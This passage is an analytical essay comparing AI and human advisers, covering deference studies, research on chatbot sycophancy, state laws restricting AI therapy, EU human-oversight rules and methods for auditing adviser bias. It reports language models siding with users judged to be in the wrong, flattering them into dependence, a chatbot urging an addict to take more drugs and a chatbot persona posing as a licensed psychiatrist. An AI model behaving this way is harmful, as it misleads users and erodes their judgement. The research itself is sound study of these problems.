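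The chatbot seems to have adjusted its advice to the person. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with people who wanted to keep some, it suggested giving £36.7 on average. If an adviser moves towards the person's plan, the person has little to defer to. If someone plans to give £30 and the chatbot recommends £30, the weight of advice can't be calculated, because it divides by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, which is zero.

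People may also have trusted the chatbot about facts, such as the cost of a mosquito net, without thinking it could settle how generous they should be, which depends on what each person cares about. Most people seem to have largely made up their minds before the chat, since the reported statistics imply that the provisional amounts explain about two-thirds of the variation in the final ones.

Participants reported that the chatbot had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisers had (d = 0.27), but there was no matching difference in their donations. So even people's own reports of how much an adviser influenced them are an unreliable measure of deference.

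Advice can affect such decisions in other settings. Maier and colleagues cite research in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a human or an AI had written it, and economic games in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did. The advisers in these studies couldn't adjust their messages to the person's reply, which may be why their advice had more effect.

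### What people reported weeks later

A larger trial seems to show much more deference. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. A randomly chosen comparison group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

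Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Many people evidently say yes even when little is at stake, so the first figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's lives. People may also say yes because they think the researchers want them to.

Following a chatbot's advice isn't always deference, because the chatbot may have recommended what the person already planned to do. However, people were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. They probably hadn't already planned to do what that advice recommended, which suggests that existing plans don't fully explain why people followed advice.

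The researchers also gave some versions of the chatbot information about the user, such as their age and answers to earlier questions. This increased the share of users who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small, but it fits the framework of Lu and his co-authors, in which people resist machines that don't treat them as individuals. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation might have a larger effect.

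Even when their problem was very severe, 62% of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and the rate didn't clearly fall as the stakes rose. However, most participants had fairly mild problems. A filter also blocked potentially harmful replies that 22 participants would otherwise have seen, so the trial can't show whether people would have recognised bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were bad, so people don't seem to follow AI advice blindly.

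The advice had no lasting benefit compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

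The trial had no human advisers, so we don't know whether people would have followed a friend or counsellor more often than a chatbot. It suggests that people's willingness to follow a chatbot is weak evidence that its advice is good for them.

### How agreement earns trust

The best evidence on sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, affirmed what people had done or planned to do. They tested the models on ordinary requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

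According to the paper's headline figure, AI affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be an average of percentage-point differences, since the figures for the three sets were 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of actions in the ordinary requests, and humans affirmed 39%.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

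People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues describe this as sycophancy promoting dependence, though they measured only people's intentions to use it again.

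The comparison had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from one version's agreement and how much from the other's criticism. The quarrels were also real ones that nobody else had judged, and some participants were presumably in the right, which would make the critical version the biased one for them.

In another experiment, 801 people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. As with the labels on therapists' replies, people trusted the same words less when they thought an AI had written them. But the agreeable reply affected their judgement about as much under either label, so trusting it less didn't protect them from its influence. In the donation experiment, by contrast, people trusted the chatbot more but didn't give any differently.

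Believing that the adviser was objective strengthened the effect of agreement. Many participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants mentioned objectivity about as often when the model agreed with them as when it criticised them. The widespread belief that computers are impartial may therefore make people more vulnerable to one that flatters them.

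### Whether people are less sycophantic

The comparison between AI and humans is the most disputed part of this research. Maier and colleagues object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to be argumentative. A friend who hears about a quarrel will probably be kinder than a crowd of strangers. The human rate of affirmation for the 2,000 posts about conflicts was also zero by design, because the researchers had kept only posts that the forum condemned.

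In a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also questioned whether popular online comments and expert answers were the right standard (quoted in the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026). Meng accepted the experimental evidence that agreement affects people's intentions. Cheng and colleagues replied, under the same title, that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that any single human standard is imperfect. They had also tested their results against the judgements of people paid to rate the posts, and reached similar conclusions.

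Popular Reddit advice isn't necessarily good, either. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models as more effective and warmer than Reddit's. A model can therefore be too agreeable and still give better advice than Reddit users.

The donation experiment is a fairer comparison, because its human advisers had the same task as the chatbot and no audience to impress. The chatbot still affirmed people's plans far more often, at 87% compared with 47% for the humans. These rates are close to those for ordinary requests in the earlier study, although Maier and colleagues also counted implicit affirmation, such as advice that took the plan for granted.

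But only 3% of the human advisers challenged the person's plan, and none of the chatbots did. In about half the chats with a human, the adviser neither affirmed nor challenged the plan, perhaps because many advisers said so little. People may be less sycophantic than chatbots partly because they put less effort into the conversation, which wouldn't make them better advisers.

### Choosing between advisers that agree in different ways

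A chatbot can agree with someone's decision, with their reasons, or with both. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of agreement people prefer. The 121 participants answered a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

For example, suppose the questionnaire showed that a father cared more about other people than about achievement, and the dilemma was whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for his children. The researchers assumed his values favoured turning it down. One adviser recommended turning it down because his children needed him, and another because he would then be free for a bigger job later. The third recommended accepting it because the extra money would help him care for his family.

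In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that matched both their reasons and their decision in 31% of choices, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view based on values they share.

If so, people don't simply want agreement, which would be good news for an unbiased adviser. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do. The father may care about others and still want the promotion. The third adviser would then be recommending what he wanted and giving him an unselfish reason for it, which is close to flattery. Also, the other two advisers both recommended the decision that his values supposedly favoured, and together they received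 60% of the choices.

The preference for the third adviser disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as responding to a conflict or screening job applicants. They could also refuse all the advisers, and did so 12% of the time when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. People who put one value clearly above another were more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or let it draft a message. So people don't always hand over a decision, even to an adviser built around their own values.

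### Embarrassing problems

People might also choose a chatbot because they don't want a human to know what they have done. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, written for MIT's business school, describes three experiments on this by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang.

In the first experiment, 965 people imagined having a large credit-card debt, some from unavoidable medical bills and others from frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing. The second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how skilled the advisers were. People turned to AI if the problem was embarrassing enough or the AI seemed skilled enough.

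The researchers conclude that people weigh how competent an adviser is against how much they fear its judgement. The student might choose her counsellor for advice on maths and a chatbot for advice on a failed exam she has hidden from her parents.

This seems to contradict the experiments by Ayabakan, Raimi and colleagues, in which people thought chatbots were more judgemental than human professionals. But those participants didn't have to confide anything. Someone who has wasted her savings may accept a chatbot's hasty answer to avoid a human's contempt.

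In the third experiment, people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% when writing to an AI. Excuses can mislead an adviser, so the AI may have received a more accurate account. But a more accurate account helps little if the AI then affirms whatever the person did. A human who hears a more flattering story might still be more willing to doubt it.

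Fear of judgement also resembles fear of bias. A woman who expects a mechanic or financial adviser to think her foolish because she is a woman could ask a chatbot instead, both to avoid being judged and to avoid biased advice. It's unclear from the published account whether the researchers compared men with women.

### Why trust is poor evidence of low bias

Suppose 100 people have each had a quarrel and believe they were right, but half of them were wrong. One adviser tells them all they were right. Another judges 90% of each group correctly, so it sides with 45 of the people who were right and 5 of those who were wrong. If people trust any adviser who agrees with them, 100 people will trust the first adviser and only 50 will trust the second, although the first made 50 mistakes and the second made 10.

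Real people aren't won over quite so easily by agreement. In the donation experiment, people who thought their adviser agreed with them more tended to trust it more, but the correlation was only 0.22 for the chatbot and 0.38 for the human advisers. Participants rated the chatbot 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic than the human advisers. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, agreement explains about 0.14 to 0.24 standard deviations of extra trust, or roughly 15–25% of the chatbot's lead in trust. The facts and reasons it gave probably explain more. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, overall sycophancy didn't clearly predict whether people followed the advice either, though flattery did in an exploratory analysis.

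A chatbot that agrees with every user can still repeat a bias that affects some groups more than others. Suppose that, among students with the same grades, 50% of girls and 30% of boys already plan to take the standard maths course, perhaps because people have told the girls that maths is for boys. A chatbot that affirms every plan will recommend the standard course to the same shares of girls and boys as the biased counsellor in the earlier calculation, even though the chatbot has no preference for boys.

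An audit that changes only the student's name or description would miss this, because the chatbot affirms a given plan whoever proposes it. The students wouldn't notice either, since each would get the answer she hoped for. Each might well think the chatbot fairer than her counsellor. A girl who then took the standard course would be following her own earlier decision rather than deferring to the chatbot.

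A school could test for the problem by giving its AI system the same grades twice, once with a student who says she is leaning towards the standard course and once with a student who says she prefers the advanced one. Some difference would be reasonable, because a student's preference should carry some weight. But if the recommendation always matches the preference, the system adds nothing to the student's own judgement. A student can partly avoid the problem by asking for a recommendation before she says which course she prefers.

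## How institutions decide which adviser to trust

A student can ask a chatbot about maths courses even if her school disapproves. But her school decides whose recommendation goes on her record, and her state may decide whether a clinic can offer her an AI therapist. Even if an AI system is less biased than a human counsellor, its advice may not count unless these institutions allow it. Most of their rules depend little on how biased either adviser is.

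### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

Since August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has prohibited anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but needs the client's written consent to use it on recorded sessions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, but it may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

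The Act never mentions bias. Even if a clinic showed that its AI treats Black and white patients more equally than its therapists do, it couldn't let the AI talk to patients.

Illinois lawmakers were worried about safety. Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) reports that Bob Morgan, who drafted the bill, had heard from a therapist about a chatbot that told someone with an addiction to take more drugs. The governor also wanted to protect the jobs of the state's mental-health workers, which AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* criticises as a motive unrelated to patients.

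A licence is a reasonable stand-in for safety when nobody has tested the alternative. It shows that the therapist has had some training, and a patient can complain to a regulator who can revoke the licence. In the University of Minnesota's account of the 2025 tests, licensed therapists also gave appropriate replies far more often than chatbots did. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace that she could imagine acceptable chatbots if experts helped to design and rigorously test them and humans monitored them. But the Illinois Act provides no way for a better AI to qualify, so even a chatbot that met all these conditions couldn't offer therapy there.

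The ban led the therapy app Ash to stop accepting users in Illinois almost at once, as Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports. Enforcement depends on complaints, and the official in charge declined to discuss specific examples with the Daily Herald. No fine under the Act seems to have become public. Sara Gerke, a law scholar at the University of Illinois, doubts that $10,000 is enough to deter companies. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*, she also points out that patients can still turn to ChatGPT for something like therapy.

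The ban may make it harder for patients to get a less biased adviser. It covers products sold as therapy, which the state can inspect most easily. Patients who can't get a therapist will probably use general chatbots instead, which Wright says tell people what they want to hear.

### Licences and human contact in other states

The Kentucky House passed a similar bill, the General Assembly's *House Bill 455* (2026), by 88 votes to 7 on 23 February 2026. The bill went to a Senate committee the next day and had gone no further when the session ended on 15 April, the date given in the Legislative Research Commission's *General Assembly Action 2026 Regular Session* (2026). Some accounts, including Times Higher Education's *‘AI should support student services, not impersonate them’* (2026), mistakenly say that Kentucky passed the law in February.

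The bill would have reserved therapy for licensed professionals and required them to approve any treatment plan that an AI drafted. An earlier version, like the Illinois Act, also prohibited AI from interacting directly with clients or detecting their emotions. The Kentucky Psychological Association objected that this would rule out useful tools for teaching and therapy homework, and the House removed both restrictions, according to Ladd (2026), in *KY House advances ‘guardrails’ for artificial intelligence in mental health therapy*.

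The bill's sponsor, Kim Banta, said she wanted "a human to interact with other humans" in the treatment of mental illness. This differs from the reason for licensing. A state could in principle license an AI that passed its tests, but no test result would satisfy someone who thinks therapy should be a relationship between two people. Patients who feel a chatbot can't understand them have a similar objection.

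Five other states enacted restrictions in 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws rely mostly on states' power to license mental-health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Illinois and Nevada, but "ban" is too strong for some of these laws. Tennessee only prohibits presenting an AI as a qualified mental-health professional. Colorado allows an AI to take part in a therapeutic conversation if the therapist is also present in real time (National Law Review, *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*).

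Colorado legislator Javier Mabrey called chatbots "biased, unlicensed tools" in a press release carried by EIN Presswire, *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect*. But the state's restrictions don't depend on whether a particular chatbot is biased, and a developer who proved that its chatbot was unbiased would still face the objection that it is unlicensed.

Nevada's law is the closest to our student's case. It bars schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the maker of a wellness app. The rest of the law is about mental health, so advice on maths courses may fall outside it. But a counsellor can't easily separate the two, because a student may ask about dropping advanced maths when she is having trouble sleeping.

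Utah and California have been more permissive. Utah allows mental-health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are AI. California's governor vetoed a ban on 30 September 2026, partly because it would have required clinicians to approve even routine screening decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Disclosure leaves the choice to patients, but the AI label makes people less willing to consult a chatbot and gives no information about its bias or the therapist's.

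A state can also use its existing licensing laws. Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave an investigator an invalid licence number. The board accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully, according to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). That charge is about whether Emilie was entitled to practise, so the board doesn't have to compare the character's advice with a real psychiatrist's.

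### A person who can overrule the machine

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead allows AI systems to influence important decisions about people's lives but requires that a person be able to overrule them. This requirement, set out in Article 14, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions or assess what level of education someone should receive, which would probably cover one that recommends maths courses. In employment, they include systems that filter job applications or help decide on promotions and dismissals.

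The developer must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 also names automation bias as a danger overseers should be able to keep in mind, especially when the system makes recommendations for a human's decision. Another article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

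The duties for education and employment were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law came into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Bias matters more under the EU AI Act than in Illinois, because developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of the person overseeing the system. Article 14 also warns about relying on the system too much but not about ignoring it, which is what the Swiss employment counsellors did. A school counsellor who rejected every recommendation that a girl take advanced maths would be using the power that Article 14 is meant to guarantee.

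Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies often give people a task they can't do. He reviewed 41 of them and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. In that research, people struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and to correct its errors. Green concludes that oversight rules can make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm look safe and shifting the blame to front-line staff when it fails. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

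Human overseers can correct some of a system's errors. In child protection, for example, hotline staff investigated many families whose risk scores were wrongly low. Overseers may also know something the system doesn't, as some of the Swedish employment counsellors did, and removing them would lose this information.

But these successes involve single cases. Green's argument is much stronger for bias against a group, which nobody can see in a single case. To catch this kind of bias, a school needs someone to analyse its records, even if a counsellor approves each recommendation.

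Green's standard should apply to human advisers too. If an agency has to show that its staff can correct an algorithm, it should also have to show how well they advise people without one. Otherwise agencies will keep using unaided counsellors by default because nobody has tested them.

### What professional bodies ask for

Professional guidance leaves more of the decision to the counsellor. In its 2025 ethical guidance on AI, the American Psychological Association asks psychologists to watch for bias in the tools they use and to keep responsibility for their own decisions. It treats bias as a reason for caution about a tool, but doesn't compare the tool's bias with the psychologist's to decide which to trust.

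The American School Counselor Association's ethical standards come closer to testing human counsellors for bias. Under these standards, counsellors should review student data for disparities by characteristics such as sex, race and family income. A counsellor could apply this to his own work by comparing the courses he recommended to boys and girls with the same grades. The standards don't require him to defer to an AI system that does better.

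In the Times Higher Education article, two Australian academics, Michael Cowling and Joseph Crawford, give universities more detailed advice on counselling, careers and general student support. They would let a chatbot answer routine questions, book appointments and help a student prepare for a conversation with an adviser, but wouldn't let it counsel or diagnose anyone. They also say students should always be able to see how to reach a human.

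Cowling and Crawford also recommend equity testing, because a chatbot that feels welcoming to some students may feel like surveillance to others. They would judge the chatbot by whether students at risk get help sooner and find it useful, and they warn against counting lower costs as success. These are good tests, and a university could apply all of them to its human advisers too, but Cowling and Crawford propose them only for the chatbot.

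### Comparing a counsellor with an AI system

A school or agency could start by having its counsellors and the AI system independently make recommendations from the same few hundred old files. This is slightly unfair to the counsellors, who normally meet the student, so the school should also compare some live cases in which the AI gets a summary of the meeting.

Next, it would change only the details that indicate group membership. The AI can judge the same file twice, once as a girl's and once as a boy's, provided each attempt starts afresh. A counsellor would recognise the file the second time, so each counsellor should see it only once, with a randomly chosen name. Having several counsellors judge some of the same files, and running the AI several times on each, would help because disagreement between the judgments reveals noise.

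Smaller biases take more files to detect. The gap in the earlier example, between 50% and 30%, needed about 90 boys and 90 girls. For a gap between 45% and 40%, the usual formula gives about 1,500 of each, if every file is judged only once. A single school won't have that many, so a district or state would have to run the test. Smaller samples may be enough for the AI, because comparing each file with an otherwise identical copy removes the differences between students.

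The school would then track what happened to students, but it would face the same selective labels problem that complicated the Swedish study. If there are more suitable students than places, allocating the places among them by lottery would allow a fair comparison. Outcomes can also be biased. If employers discriminate against immigrants, an algorithm that correctly predicts who will be hired will give immigrants lower scores, and this will raise its measured accuracy.

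Counsellors should record every override and their reason for it before they know the outcome. The reason should be specific enough for someone to check later, such as "She starts a job on Monday" rather than "not a good fit", which could conceal bias. Suppose a counsellor reverses 30% of the AI's recommendations of advanced maths for girls and 10% of those for boys. He may have good reasons, but the school should ask to see them. It should ask carefully, because counsellors who fear blame may stop overriding the AI even when it is wrong.

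### When the more accurate adviser is more biased

The comparison may not produce a clear winner. Suppose both advisers forecast each girl's chance of passing advanced maths. The counsellor's forecasts are 5 points too low on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of 6 points around that average. The AI's are only 1 point too low, but their spread is 9 points. A common measure of total error combines the two:

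mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the square of the spread. The counsellor scores 5² + 6² = 61, and the AI scores 1² + 9² = 82. A lower score is better, so the counsellor is more accurate for girls even though he is more biased against them.

The school could average the two forecasts. If their errors are independent, the average has a variance of (36 + 81) / 4 = 29.25. Its bias is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 points, because both advisers err in the same direction. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives a total of 9 + 29.25 = 38.25, much lower than for either adviser alone. Assuming independence is generous, since the same teacher's grades may mislead both advisers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the total would be 51.75, still below the counsellor's 61.

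But the average keeps more than half of the counsellor's bias, and this matters a great deal if the school uses a cut-off. Suppose it recommends the advanced course to anyone with a forecast of at least 70%. The table shows what would happen to students whose true chance is 72%, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and neither adviser is biased for or against boys.

| Source of the forecast | Mean squared error for girls | Boys recommended | Girls recommended |
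|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 61 | 63% | 31% |
| AI system | 82 | 59% | 54% |
| Equal average of the two | 38.25 | 64% | 43% |
| Equal average after removing both biases | 29.25 | 64% | 64% |

All these students should get the recommendation. The counsellor gives it to twice as many boys as girls, while the AI treats them almost equally. The average is the most accurate of the first three but still leaves a gap of about 22 percentage points between boys and girls.

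The last row shows that the school may not have to choose between the two advisers. Once it knows the size of each adviser's bias, it can subtract that bias and keep the benefit of two opinions. This requires good estimates, and the biases may change when a new counsellor arrives or the developer updates the AI. Adding points only to girls' forecasts also treats students differently by sex, which the law may forbid. Showing the counsellor his own figures and testing him again would be safer.

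The school can also reduce the AI's noise by averaging several attempts at each file. If all the noise varied from one attempt to the next, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 81 to 20.25 and the total error to 21.25, the best result so far. In practice, some of the error will be the same each time, for example because the file leaves out that the student was ill before her exam. Even so, running the AI four times costs much less than having four counsellors read every file.

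If the conflict remains, the choice of adviser should depend on the kind of decision. For course placement, I would give more weight to equal treatment. The AI's larger errors affect boys and girls equally and may cancel out over several years of recommendations, whereas the counsellor's bias holds back the same group each time. For a suicidal patient or a child in danger, later decisions can't make up for a single mistake, so the institution should prefer the adviser that misses fewer emergencies. It should still check whether the missed emergencies are concentrated in one group.

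When the AI and the human counsellor disagree about a student, a second counsellor could review the file without knowing who recommended what. Reviewing only these cases would limit how many recommendations anyone has to check.

### Who gives the first recommendation

The school must also decide which adviser students get by default, and this choice can influence whose advice they follow. Before the release of ChatGPT, Bambauer and Risch asked more than 4,000 Americans, for *Worse Than Human?*, whether a human or an algorithm should make a decision about them. Each person read about one of four decisions: a coffee-shop gift card, a traffic fine, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial. The researchers assigned the decision at random to a human or an algorithm, described the advantages of each, and let people switch.

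When people didn't know either error rate and everything else was equal, 65% preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm. But they readily chose the algorithm when it was faster, cheaper or more accurate, and cost influenced their choice more than accuracy did. They also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker they had been given.

The survey didn't test bias, and its algorithms made decisions instead of giving advice. Still, it suggests that a school could get more students to follow its AI system just by putting the system's recommendation on the form first. High uptake would then be poor evidence that students thought the AI was fairer. The default's influence is also a reason to finish the comparison before choosing a default.

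### Asking a language model to judge

A school without a statistician might ask a language model to compare the two sets of recommendations, but the model may have its own biases. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave language models adapted versions of the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion and of a later survey of trust.

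In mid-2024, researchers asked eight AI models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. Every model trusted the human more, by 5 to 31 points on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by each and asked them to bet an imaginary $100 on one of the two. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the more accurate one in half the trials, so an unbiased judge would have picked the algorithm half the time. The models picked it 69.9% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance.

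The models expressed trust in humans but then bet on algorithms, including some that were clearly worse. When both forecasters were labelled as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude 4.5. The average gap in trust between the algorithm and the human had nearly vanished, though all six models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger forecaster. They still seemed to do this more reliably when the stronger forecaster was the algorithm, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

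None of these tasks asked a model to judge which adviser was less biased, and developers have released stronger models since. The models' leanings changed in under two years, so the next model may not lean the same way. A school can protect itself by calling the advisers A and B, removing any wording that reveals which is the AI, and swapping the labels to see whether the verdict changes. The same steps would help with human judges, because the labels "AI" and "human" influence them too.
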